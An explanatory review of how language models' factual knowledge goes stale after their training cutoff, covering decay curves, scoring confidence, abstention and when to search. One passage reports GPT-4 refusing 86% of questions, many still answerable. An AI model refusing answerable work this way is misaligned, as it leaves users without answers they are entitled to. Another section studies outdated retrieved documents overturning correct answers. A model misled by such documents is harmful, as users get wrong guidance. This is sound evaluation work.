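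Better predictions can also help in choosing a model. On one task, sorting scientific papers by subject from their titles, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest historical mean in all 11 years tested. Qwen3 32B with reasoning was the best model in ten of those years, but Llama's lead on older papers kept its average higher. Across all the tasks, choosing by the latest yearly score picked the best model more often than choosing by the historical mean. It also roughly halved the number of choices that scored more than two points below the best model.

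The latest monthly score was worse than the historical mean for choosing a model, even though its average error was smaller. If one month's tasks are hard, every model scores lower, and predicting that shared drop reduces the error without helping to rank the models. After Thomas and colleagues removed the part of the error that all models shared, the monthly improvement shrank from 20% to 3%. The yearly improvement fell only from 35% to 26%, and Chronos-2 still improved the choice of model for both monthly and yearly scores.

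These results mostly don't measure how knowledge goes out of date after a cutoff. Four of the 12 task sets end between 2019 and 2022, before the cutoff of every model tested. Most of the others start between 2006 and 2017 and run to 2024 or 2025, so only their last year or two could be new to the models. Most tasks also supply the text the model needs. One scores only whether a summary has exactly three bullet points and at most 50 words. The one set that asks for facts from memory, StreamingQA, uses news from 2007 to 2020.

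So the study largely measures how scores vary with the date of the item, and they can vary this way even without a cutoff effect. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that models do best on historical and timeless French trivia and worst on questions about recent decades, most of which precede the models' cutoffs. The researchers think this is because training text covers recent news and media events less consistently.

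Thomas and colleagues ran one check limited to months after each model's cutoff, using programming problems published from 2023 to 2025. Using the latest score instead of the historical mean reduced the error by 49%, or by 39% when the past scores also had to come from after the cutoff. The advice to rely on recent scores therefore seems to hold after the cutoff, at least for programming, but the check doesn't measure how fast a model's knowledge goes out of date.

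### Medical guidelines: a slope instead of a cliff

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for a drop in models' knowledge of medical advice at the training cutoff. They compared successive versions of clinical guidelines from the same organizations and turned the differences into 721 multiple-choice questions. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". The current guidelines date from 2008 to 2026.

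The 14 models chose the current recommendation between 45% and 71% of the time. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the current guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. This is surprising because every question is about a recommendation that changed, so a model trained before the change should have only the old version in its training data.

Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in training text, while other documents go on citing an established guideline for years. *LibEvoBench* similarly attributes its decline before the cutoff to less code having accumulated that uses the newest releases. This scarcity probably explains some of the slope, but not a decline that continues past the cutoff. The training text contains nothing from guidelines published after the cutoff, so accuracy should level off there. If it really keeps falling,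 the newer questions may also be harder.

The lack of a drop could also mean that models can often answer without having read the guideline. Clinical trials usually come out before the recommendations based on them, so a model's training data may include the evidence for a recommendation published after its cutoff. Models may also tend to choose whichever option looks more modern, which would get many post-cutoff questions right by luck. When Guan and colleagues asked what the older guideline had recommended, and gave its year, accuracy was only 25% to 54% of what it was for current guidelines.

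Finally, the test may be too small to show a drop. It has on average 38 questions per guideline year, so the 95% range for a single year's accuracy is about 16 points either way. Guan and colleagues' trend test detects a steady tendency to fall, but it can't distinguish a gradual decline from a sudden drop.

Testing models with different cutoffs on guidelines from different years could separate some of these explanations. If newer guidelines are harder, all the models' performance should decline over the same guideline years. If the cause is a lack of training text, the decline should start later for models with later cutoffs.

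### Fitting a decay curve

Accuracy on a fixed panel of facts should decline gradually, because nearly all the facts are still true just after the cutoff and then change one by one. Accuracy dropped sharply on LLMLagBench's news questions because each was about a new event.

The examiner can estimate the half-life of each kind of fact from the dated list, without using the model's answers. If $D$ facts changed during the test period, the half-life is

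$$h = \ln 2 \times \frac{T}{D}$$

where $T$ is the total time for which the original answers stayed true. A fact that changed after four months adds four months to $T$, and one that never changed adds the full 18.

In the worked example, 129 of the 200 fast-changing facts are expected to change, and the original answers stay true for a total of about 187 years. The half-life is therefore 0.693 × 187 / 129, or 1.0 year. Multiplying and dividing the half-life by $e^{1.96/\sqrt{D}}$, where $D$ is the number of changes, gives an approximate 95% range, here 0.8 to 1.2 years. With only 25 changes, the range for the slow-changing facts is much wider, from 14 to 30 years. Both ranges should be wider if one event changed several facts at once.

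As before, survival for the whole panel is the groups' average, weighted by their shares $w_k$:

$$S(t) = \sum_k w_k\, 2^{-t/h_k}$$

The last column below shows what happens if the examiner instead fits a single half-life to the 18-month result. That half-life is 4.1 years.

| Years since cutoff | Slow facts still true | Middle group | Fast facts | All 1,000 | Single half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
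| 0.5 | 98.3% | 91.7% | 70.7% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| 1 | 96.6% | 84.1% | 50.0% | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| 1.5 | 94.9% | 77.1% | 35.4% | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| 3 | 90.1% | 59.5% | 12.5% | 65.4% | 60.3% |
| 5 | 84.1% | 42.0% | 3.1% | 55.3% | 43.1% |

The two curves are close for the first two years, so early results wouldn't reveal the mistake. By five years, the curve with a single half-life underestimates the share of facts that are still unchanged by 12 percentage points. It predicts that half of the facts will have changed after 4.1 years, but that will actually take about 6.5 years.

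The mixture goes out of date more slowly over time because the fast-changing facts change first. In the first year, 16.5% of all the facts change. In the fifth year, only 7.5% of the remaining facts do, because most of them belong to the slow group, although no individual fact has become more stable. The same thing can happen within a group, since some football clubs replace their coaches much more often than others. If a group's own curve flattens, plotting the share still true each month is better than fitting a half-life.

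To get from the facts to the model's accuracy $A(t)$, the examiner also needs $u$, the share of unchanged facts the model gets right, and $v$, the share of changed facts it gets right:

$$A(t) = u\,S(t) + v\,(1 - S(t))$$

In the messier version of the worked example, the model is right on 618 of the 777 unchanged facts and 42 of the 223 changed ones, so $u$ is 79.5% and $v$ is 18.8%. If $u$ and $v$ stay the same, accuracy falls from 66% at 18 months to about 58% at three years.

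A frozen model doesn't change, so $u$ should stay about level within a group. If it falls, the provider has probably changed something, such as the system prompt or the model version. Across the whole panel, $u$ can drift because the facts that remain unchanged are increasingly slow-changing ones, which the model may answer more accurately. The value of $v$ may well fall over time, since changes announced before the cutoff tend to take effect soon after it.

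The results for each kind of fact could look like this, using the simpler version in which the model repeats 85% of the list:

| Facts | Changed in 18 months | Half-life (95% range) | Accuracy at 18 months | Projected accuracy at 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 slow | 25 | 20 years (14–30) | 80.6% | 76.6% |
| 300 middle | 69 | 4 years (3.2–5.1) | 65.7% | 50.5% |
| 200 fast | 129 | 1 year (0.8–1.2) | 30.0% | 10.6% |
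| All 1,000 | 223 | No single value | 66.0% | 55.6% |

The total doesn't show how much the groups differ. Between 18 months and three years, accuracy falls by 4 points for the slow facts and by 19 for the fast ones. The three-year figures assume that facts will keep changing at the same rate. The examiner can test this assumption now by taking a list of the same kinds of facts from three years ago and counting how many are still true.

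## Scoring confidence in facts that may have changed

A decay curve predicts a model's accuracy, and it also shows how confident the model should be. At the cutoff, the only doubt is whether the model learned the fact. Later, the fact must also have survived. If $k$ is the chance that the stored answer was right at the cutoff, and $S(t)$ is the survival probability used since the first worked example, an honest confidence at lead time $t$ is

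$$c(t) = k\,S(t)$$

This leaves out the small chance that a wrong answer has since become right. In the simpler version of the worked example, the model has learned 85% of the list, so its confidence at the cutoff should be 85% in every group. After 18 months, it should be 81% for the slow-changing facts, 66% for the middle group and 30% for the fast-changing ones. If the model still gives 85% for every group, its confidence correctly reflects how much of the list it learned but doesn't account for the time since the cutoff.

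To make this adjustment, a model needs today's date, the approximate date its knowledge ends, and a rough estimate of how long each kind of fact stays true.

### Brier and log scores

The Brier score and the log score can both grade a model's stated confidence. The simplest claim to start with is that the stored answer still holds, assuming it was right at the cutoff. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to this claim, and let $o$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it isn't. The Brier score is the average of $(p-o)^2$ over all the questions. The log score is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both.

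Facts with a one-year half-life have a 35.4% chance of surviving 18 months. A model that gives them 95% can expect a Brier score of

$$0.354 \times 0.05^2 + 0.646 \times 0.95^2 = 0.584$$

Here are the expected scores for several levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.634 | 2.98 |
| 95% | 0.584 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 35.4% | 0.229 | 0.65 |
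| 10% | 0.293 | 0.88 |

The survival probability gets the best score in both columns, and this is no accident. If the true chance is $q$, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster can't change $q(1-q)$, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when $p = q$. For the log score, the slope of the expected score with respect to $p$ is

$$\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

which is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when $p$ is above it, so the minimum is again at $p = q$. Statisticians call scores with this property proper.

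Some sensible-looking scores don't reward honest reporting. Under the average absolute error, $|p-o|$, a model whose actual confidence is 35.4% has an expected error of 0.457 if it reports that figure and 0.354 if it reports 0%, so the score would reward it for exaggerating its certainty.

The two proper scores, Brier and log, differ most in how they penalize wrong answers given with near-certainty. Raising confidence in a wrong answer from 95% to 99% adds less than 0.1 to the Brier score but more than 1 to the log score, and a single wrong answer given with 100% confidence makes the log score infinite. Models often give outdated answers with high confidence, and a few of these can dominate an average log score, so the Brier score is safer to report as the main result.

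A raw Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests models on prediction-market questions, gives 0.15 to 0.20 as typical for the best human forecasters. In the worked example, a perfectly honest forecaster would score 0.048 on the slow facts and 0.229 on the fast ones. Someone with no special ability could therefore beat the best forecasters' typical score by answering only questions about slow facts.

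### Calibration error

Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from accuracy. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, sort a model's answers by confidence and divide them into ten groups of equal size. In each group they take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, then average the ten gaps.

A model can have no calibration error and still be of little help in telling which facts have changed. Here are three ways to forecast whether the 1,000 facts in the worked example are still true, leaving aside chance variation:

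| Confidence that the old answer holds | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% for every fact | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| 77.7% for every fact | 0 | 0.173 |
| 94.9%, 77.1% or 35.4%, depending on the group | 0 | 0.123 |

Assigning 77.7% confidence to every fact is perfectly calibrated, because 77.7% of the facts are still true. But it doesn't distinguish facts that rarely change, such as a country's capital, from facts that change often, such as a football team's coach.

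A formula that Murphy published in 1973 separates these two qualities. It splits the Brier score into reliability (the penalty for miscalibration), resolution (the reward for telling likely cases from unlikely ones) and uncertainty (how mixed the outcomes are):

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Uncertainty is 0.173 in all three rows. Always forecasting 95% adds a reliability penalty of 0.030, and forecasting by group gives a resolution of about 0.051.

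### Predicting how long a fact will last

The forecast by group needs someone to sort the facts and estimate the half-lives. Zhang and Choi tried to have a program do this for any fact. They worked with two question-answering systems: T5, which answers from its weights, and DPR, which looks for the answer in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. For both, a separate program trained on 2018 answers estimated the chance $c$ that a given answer was right. The method then adjusts $c$ as follows:

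1. Turn the question and the system's answer into a statement, such as "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens."
2. Add the word "lasting" and two blanks, and have a small language model (BERT) estimate how likely each of 13 durations is, from seconds to centuries. Zhang and Choi trained this model mainly on Wikidata facts with known dates.
3. Work out the gap $m$ between the system's training date and the date of the question.
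4. Add up the probabilities of all durations at least as long as the gap, and multiply the original confidence by the total:

$$c_m = c \sum_{d \ge m} P(d)$$

Suppose the duration model gives a fact a 20% chance of lasting one year, 30% for two years, 40% for five years and 10% for a decade. The durations longer than three years total 50%, so after a three-year gap an original confidence of 80% falls to 40%. Zhang and Choi also tried a version that predicts a single duration, keeps the confidence unchanged until that time has passed, and then sets it to zero.

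They tested both versions on 322 questions that people had typed into a search engine. The answers to 157 of these questions changed between 2018 and 2021.

| | T5 | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against 2018 answers | 36.0% | 37.9% |
| Accuracy against 2021 answers | 17.4% | 17.1% |
| Calibration error in 2021, no adjustment | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| Same cut in confidence for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
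| Separate adjustment for each fact | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Zero confidence wherever the answer had changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

The fall in accuracy is about what we would expect from facts going out of date. About 51% of the answers stayed the same, and 51% of T5's original 36.0% is 18.4%, close to the 17.4% it scored. The adjustment returned T5's calibration error to its 2018 level of 0.13. Computing the last row of the table requires knowing which answers had changed, so it serves only as a reference.

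Zhang and Choi compared adjusting confidence in each fact separately with a uniform cut that removed the same total amount of confidence. Adjusting each fact separately worked better, but most of the gain came from lowering confidence in all facts, since the uniform cut alone achieved nearly two thirds of the improvement for T5 and almost 90% for DPR.

The results are less clear on whether the method picks out the right facts. T5's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.766 before the adjustment and 0.765 after it, while DPR's rose from 0.629 to 0.654. Zhang and Choi also set a confidence threshold above which 55% of answers had been right in 2018. In 2021, only 27.2% of T5's answers above that threshold were right, and the adjustment raised this to 29.3%. For DPR it rose from 22.4% to 43.5%, which is higher than the 38.7% reached by setting confidence to zero for every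 fact that had changed. Doing better than perfect knowledge of what changed is probably due partly to luck, since each system had only about 55 right answers in 2021.

The predicted durations were off by more than eight years on average, although over 60% were within three years of the truth. The version that predicts a single duration was somewhat more accurate by these measures but worse calibrated (0.185 for T5). Using a spread of possible durations lowers confidence gradually, so a wrong guess hurts calibration less.

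Zhang and Choi point out that they tested only a three-year gap, on a small set of English questions. The experiment therefore can't show whether confidence would fall at the right rate between six months and five years. They also leave out when each fact became true, which can matter a lot.

### When the fact began

Let $G(x)$ be the share of facts of a given kind that last longer than $x$, and let $a$ be the age of a particular fact at the cutoff. The fact has already lasted that long, so the chance that it lasts another $t$ is

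$$S(t \mid a) = \frac{G(a+t)}{G(a)}$$

Zhang and Choi's method uses $G(t)$ instead, which treats every fact as brand new at the cutoff. With constant turnover this does no harm, because the age cancels out:

$$\frac{2^{-(a+t)/h}}{2^{-a/h}} = 2^{-t/h}$$

The survival formula in the worked example therefore needs no correction as long as its assumption of constant turnover holds. The assumption fails for fixed terms of office. If every term lasts exactly $L$ years and nobody serves twice, the office-holder is certain to remain until $a + t$ reaches $L$, and is then certain to leave.

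Many posts fit neither pattern, because some employers are more patient than others. The last column below assumes that half of all new appointments have a half-life of one year and the other half a half-life of four. The table gives the chance of surviving another 18 months:

| Time in post at the cutoff | Constant turnover, 4-year half-life | Fixed 4-year term | Mixed employers |
|---|---|---|---|
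| 6 months | 77% | 100% | 59% |
| 2 years | 77% | 100% | 66% |
| 3 years | 77% | 0% | 70% |

The longer someone on a fixed term has held a post, the less likely they are to remain in it much longer. For a football coach, a long tenure slightly raises the chance of staying, since a coach who has lasted three years probably works for a patient club. If someone on a fixed term can be re-elected, their chance of still holding the post after the term ends is their chance of winning again, rather than 0%.

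Leaving out start dates also makes the average estimate wrong. If office-holders are evenly spread across the stages of a four-year term, 62.5% of them will still be in office after 18 months. The uncorrected method gives 100%, because every term lasts longer than 18 months.

Llama 2 still named Tom Wolf as Pennsylvania's governor for 2024, and his case shows how much a start date can help. At Llama 2's training cutoff, Wolf had four months left of the eight years that a Pennsylvania governor may serve in a row. A duration model that used only this eight-year limit, without the date he took office, would have given little reason to doubt the answer.

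One of Zhang and Choi's examples is less convincing. Asked when a volcano last erupted in Iceland, a system from 2018 might answer 2010, but a new eruption began on 19 March 2021. Their duration model predicted that the answer would last ten years, so it left the system's confidence high. They attribute this to the model not knowing when the answer became true. That explanation would be right if eruptions came at regular intervals. If they come at random, the time since the last one doesn't affect when the next will come. With an average interval of ten years, an answer that was correct in 2018 would then have a 74% chance of still being correct three years later. The 2010 answer was also already wrong in 2018, because Icelandic volcanoes had erupted in 2011 and 2014.

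### Other ways to model validity

In *HALO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2025) use half-lives to remove old facts from databases of dated political events. Their program sorts facts into active and inactive classes and gives each class its own half-life. A fact's validity declines with age by the survival formula, and the program drops the fact once its validity falls below a chosen threshold. Filtering improved all five event-prediction methods they tried, on all three databases. The gains ranged from 0.01 to 3.7 points on a 0-to-100 scale that rewards ranking the right answer near the top.

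The half-life in HALO is half the average time between updates. If facts change at a constant rate, it should be $\ln 2$, or about 69%, of that average. For facts that change every two years on average, HALO would give a validity of 25% after two years, although about 37% of them would still be true. This matters little for a filter, because its threshold can be adjusted to compensate, but the numbers would be too low to use as probabilities. Ding and colleagues did not test language models or score confidence.

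A half-life curve can only fall, but some statements become relevant later, such as the announcement of a concert next month. *Chronocept* (Goel, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes validity with a lopsided bell curve over the logarithm of time, using three numbers to set its peak, width and skew. Students drew these curves for 1,254 single sentences and 524 short passages, all written by OpenAI's o1 model. The two students who judged each text agreed well, but the best program that Goel and colleagues trained to predict the curves explained only about 13% of the variation.

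*Chronocept* uses the area under the curve between two dates as the probability that a statement holds throughout that period. This definition is flawed because extending the period never reduces the area, yet a statement can't be more likely to hold for two years than for just the first. The curve may work as a rough measure of relevance, but it can't replace $S(t)$. It also has only one peak, so it doesn't suit recurring events, and *Chronocept* has no label for statements that are always true.

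### Newer models

Models can often tell that an answer is likely to change, but their confidence hardly reflects it. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to judge whether the answers to real users' questions stay the same over time. The best two, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, scored about 0.87 on a scale where random answers get 0.64 and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.81. Pletenev and colleagues also measured how uncertain 11 of the models were when they answered the questions. The correlation between this uncertainty and whether the answer could change was only 0.17 to 0.35. This fits Elbadry and colleagues' finding that confidence barely separates changed facts from unchanged ones.

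Pletenev and colleagues combined a trained classifier's estimate of changeability with five standard measures of uncertainty to predict which of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were right. Across six question sets, the change in AUROC ranged from a fall of 0.09 to a rise of 0.14. Some of the answer keys were out of date (one still lists Beijing as the next Winter Olympics host), so a method can score worse for correctly doubting an answer that has changed.

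In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested somewhat newer models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models gave a probability for each question without access to search. On questions settled after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. A constant forecast equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored 0.216, so the Claude models' skill was between 0.11 and 0.15. The smaller of two Qwen models did worse than the constant forecast.

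Li and colleagues call these questions post-cutoff, but they list later cutoffs for three of the four Claude models, the latest in January 2026. Those three could have been trained on some of the outcomes. Opus 4.1, with a March 2025 cutoff, could not have been, and it had the best score of the four, so leakage doesn't explain the result. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't break scores down by time since the cutoff. The questions are also about events, whereas a stored fact has a specific old answer that may or may not still be correct.

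*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) covers more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, but it leaves out claims whose truth changes over time. No one seems to have tested current models directly on such claims yet. The test would take little effort to run on the fixed panel from the last section. The examiner would ask each question with several dates, request the probability that the stored answer still holds on each date, and score the replies against the dated list. Dhingra and colleagues did something similar in 2021 with dates that were then in the future, so they could observe confidence falling but couldn't yet check whether it fell by the right amount.

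### Scoring "I don't know"

Many models never give a probability. They either answer or decline, and plain accuracy, like LLMLagBench's score, treats declining as a mistake. A fairer rule gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and $-L$ for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $c$, answering earns on average

$$c - L(1-c)$$

which is positive only when

$$c > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

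With no penalty, a model should always guess. With a penalty of 1, it should answer when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and to 90% with a penalty of 9.

Applied to the worked example at 18 months, the rule gives these totals for the model that learned 85% of the list:

| What the model answers | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
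| Everything | 660 | 320 | −360 | −2,400 |
| Slow and middle facts | 600 | 400 | 0 | −1,200 |
| Slow facts only | 403 | 306 | 112 | −470 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best choice in each column follows from the confidence levels of 81%, 66% and 30%. No single policy is best in every column, so the examiner has to choose the penalty before the test and tell the model what it is.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in the question itself. An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), compares this to exams that deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. (It gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on 4,326 short factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude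 Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues also had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This improved all four models' scores at every penalty when the question included the rule. It would probably help less with outdated answers, because a model that is confident in an outdated answer, such as the name of a former coach, will give it both times.

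Another approach is to decide in advance which questions a model should decline. For its questions on outdated knowledge, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts abstaining as correct if the answer has changed since the latest cutoff among the tested models. More accurate models tended to abstain less on these questions. But a frozen model can't determine which facts have changed, only which are likely to have changed. For the fast facts in the worked example, declining all 200 is the right policy at a penalty of 1, yet this grading would count about 71 of those refusals as mistakes because the old answers were still correct.

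A model can also abstain too often. In 2023, Zhang and Choi gave their questions to GPT-4 with a prompt stating its September 2021 cutoff and the date, 12 May 2023. It abstained on 86% of them, and on 79% of those whose answers had not changed between 2018 and 2021. About half of the answers had changed over that period, which implies a half-life of roughly three years. At that rate, about 69% of the answers should have still been correct 20 months after GPT-4's cutoff. If GPT-4 had learned them all, answering would have scored better on average than abstaining at any penalty below about 2.2. Abstaining on 86% makes sense only if the penalty for a wrong answer is higher than that, or if GPT-4 had learned much less than it appeared to.

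The 86% also includes some replies that most people would consider answers. Zhang and Choi counted any reply that mentioned the September 2021 cutoff or real-time information as an abstention. In one of their examples, ChatGPT correctly answered that Joe Biden was president as of its last update and advised checking a current source, but their rule counts this as an abstention.

More recent results suggest the opposite problem. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so a hedge is only a weak sign of an error. The study wasn't about outdated facts, and it counted hedges, whereas Zhang and Choi counted mentions of the cutoff, so it doesn't show that models have become less careful since 2023.

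It is best to record dated answers, such as "as of September 2021, Joe Biden", separately from undated answers and refusals. The examiner can mark each dated answer twice, against the facts on its stated date and against the facts today. If the answer is right for its stated date but wrong today, the recall was accurate and the user can see how old the information is, so it deserves a smaller penalty than the same name without a date.

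## Deciding when to hedge, look up or retrain

An answer that gives the date of its information leaves the user to check whether the fact still holds. A product with web search can check for them, but every search takes time and money. *Look It Up* (2025), which tests the search tools built into commercial models, treats whether to search as a decision for each question that balances accuracy, delay and computing resources. Half-lives make it possible to calculate when a search is worth the time and money.

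### When a lookup pays

Let $C$ be the cost of looking something up and $L$ the loss from giving an outdated answer. Assume for now that the model knew the answer at its cutoff and that a lookup always finds the current one. A lookup then pays when the chance that the fact has changed, times the loss, exceeds the cost:

$$(1-S(t))\,L > C$$

With $S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$, this is true from lead time

$$t^* = h\log_2\frac{1}{1-C/L}$$

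If a lookup costs a tenth as much as an outdated answer, the logarithm is 0.152, so lookups start to pay after about 15% of a half-life:

| Lookup cost as a share of the loss | 1-year half-life | 4-year half-life | 20-year half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 days | 3 weeks | 3.5 months |
| 0.1 | 1.8 months | 7.3 months | 3 years |
| 0.5 | 1 year | 4 years | 20 years |

Claude Fable 5's cutoff was already more than four months old at release, so at a ratio of 0.1, looking up football coaches would have been worthwhile from the first day. The harm from a wrong answer about the limit for lead in workers' blood could far outweigh the burden of a search, so the model should look up that limit every time.

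In the worked example, 18 months after the cutoff and at a ratio of 0.1, the rule is to look up the middle and fast groups and answer the slow one from memory. If the model knew the whole list at its cutoff, and each outdated answer counts as 1 and each lookup as 0.1, the total penalty is 223 for looking up nothing, 100 for looking up everything, and 75 for following the rule (50 for the 500 lookups and 25 for the slow facts that have changed).

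The model in the example had learned only 85% of the list, though, and no real lookup is perfect. A more general rule compares the accuracy of a lookup, $a$, with the honest confidence $c(t)$ from the last section:

$$(a - c(t))\,L > C$$

Here $L$ is the loss from any wrong answer. If lookups are right 96% of the time, they beat the model's memory by 15 points even on slow facts, which is more than the 10 points needed to justify a lookup. Looking up everything now gives a total loss of 140, against 167 for looking up only the middle and fast groups. The simple rule is wrong for this model because many of the errors a search would fix involve facts the model never knew, rather than facts that have changed.

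Unreliable lookups, by contrast, take longer to become worthwhile. For a model that knew every answer at its cutoff, lookups that are right 90% of the time become worthwhile only after 3.9 months, 15 months and 6.4 years for the three half-lives, more than twice as long as with perfect lookups.

A model that can't search must still decide whether to hedge. Adding "as of June 2025" takes only a few words, so a model can do it for any fact that might change. Advising the user to check a current source is more of a burden, because the user then has to do the lookup. The same formula applies, with the user's time as $C$. If $C$ is 30% of the loss from an outdated answer, the advice becomes worthwhile after about six months for a fact with a one-year half-life, after about two years for one with a four-year half-life, and never for a fact as stable as the capital of Alaska.

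Models don't seem to decide when to search by the kind of fact a question asks about. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's experiment, Mistral Small searched on 34% of the questions that contained a time cue and on 2% of the rest. Many questions about fast-changing facts have no time cue, so it would be safer to have a separate program sort questions by kind of fact and trigger the search.

### Looking up fewer than half the questions

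Zhang and Choi tried something similar with their duration model. T5 first answered from its weights, and the duration model then estimated the chance that this answer had changed in the three years since 2018. If the chance was at least 50%, DPR searched a 2021 copy of Wikipedia, and its answer replaced T5's.

| Method | Questions looked up | Right in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| T5 alone | None | 17.4% |
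| DPR with 2021 Wikipedia | All | 19.6% |
| T5, with a lookup when change was likely | 45.7% | 20.5% |

With 322 questions, the difference between 20.5% and 19.6% is three answers, so the experiment doesn't show that selective lookup is more accurate than looking up everything. It does suggest that a system can skip more than half of its lookups with little loss of accuracy.

The lookups were poor. Switching DPR from the 2018 Wikipedia to the 2021 copy raised its 2021 accuracy by only 2.5 points. Looking up every question raised accuracy by 2.2 points over T5, so by the general rule it would have been worthwhile only if the drawbacks of a lookup amounted to less than about 2% of the harm from a wrong answer. The same calculation applies to today's search tools, which are much better.

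Newer sources also did little to reduce overconfidence. DPR's calibration error was 0.370 with the 2021 Wikipedia, and 0.235 with the 2018 copy after the duration model lowered DPR's confidence. Users who care most about knowing which answers to trust might have been better off with the 2018 copy and the adjusted confidence scores.

### When the lookup returns an old answer

A search can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For each case they prepared two documents in the same format, one supporting the current answer and one supporting the old answer. They then measured how often the outdated document led a model to answer wrongly, counting only questions the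 model got right with no document.

When the outdated document appeared under a neutral heading with no instructions, it caused a Llama model to change 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model to change 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Each rate is based on just over 50 questions. The higher rates partly measure how readily the models follow instructions, so the lower ones are a better guide to ordinary search, though a real search usually returns several pages, some of them current.

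An outdated document can still mislead a model that answers correctly without it. GPT-5.5 got at least 92% of the questions right unaided, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. In the main comparison, four open models followed up-to-date documents 97–100% of the time, so they could use evidence well enough, but they also followed outdated documents.

For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document and changed only the date of the question, so that the guidance was still valid in one version and had expired in the other. Changing the date alone had little effect on the models' answers. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had expired, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

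A search tool should give the model both the page's date and the date the rule expired, when it has them. This fits the results on German law, where supplying only the provisions in force on the relevant date worked better than web search. Ranking newer documents higher is a weaker remedy. It cut the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but it helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top.

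### Memories that expire

Many assistants save notes about their users and look them up later. These notes also go out of date, and each note's lead time starts on the day the assistant saved it. A year-old note about something with a one-year half-life is as likely to be wrong as right, even if the model's training ended last week.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when such notes go out of date. In one example, a user says they cycle to work and months later mentions a broken leg. In another, a user who lives in Seattle later talks about setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. Neither user says that the old information is wrong. Each of the 400 scenarios comes with three requests. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds, one assumes that it does ("Since the user rides a bike every day…"), and one is an ordinary request whose answer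 depends on the change, such as a plan for this week's commute.

The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of the requests correctly, and GPT-5.4 handled 15.7%. In scenarios like the move to Portland, Gemini recognized the change 92% of the time when asked directly but only 30% of the time when the question was based on the old fact. Real users are likely to ask the second kind of question, because people who have just moved don't usually ask their assistant where they live.

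Retrieving the newer information was often not enough to get a correct answer. LightMem, a program that manages memories for a model, retrieved it for 77.5% of the questions that either asked about a fact directly or assumed the old one. But when the question assumed the old fact, 99% of the answers were wrong even with the newer information retrieved. LightMem had kept the old notes alongside the new ones. When it compared old notes with new information, it marked only 3.3% of them as needing an update.

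Chao and colleagues built a program that makes this decision when new information arrives. It labels each affected note as active or stale, and blocks an old note when it can't determine what has replaced it. The program raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the gain coming from the direct and assuming questions. On ordinary requests, GPT-4o mini with the program scored only 32–43%, lower than Gemini without it.

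Some of the scenarios also require guessing from weak evidence. In one, a user mentions finding a scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to infer that they no longer live in Portland. But the user could be on holiday, so asking them would be better than deleting their address.

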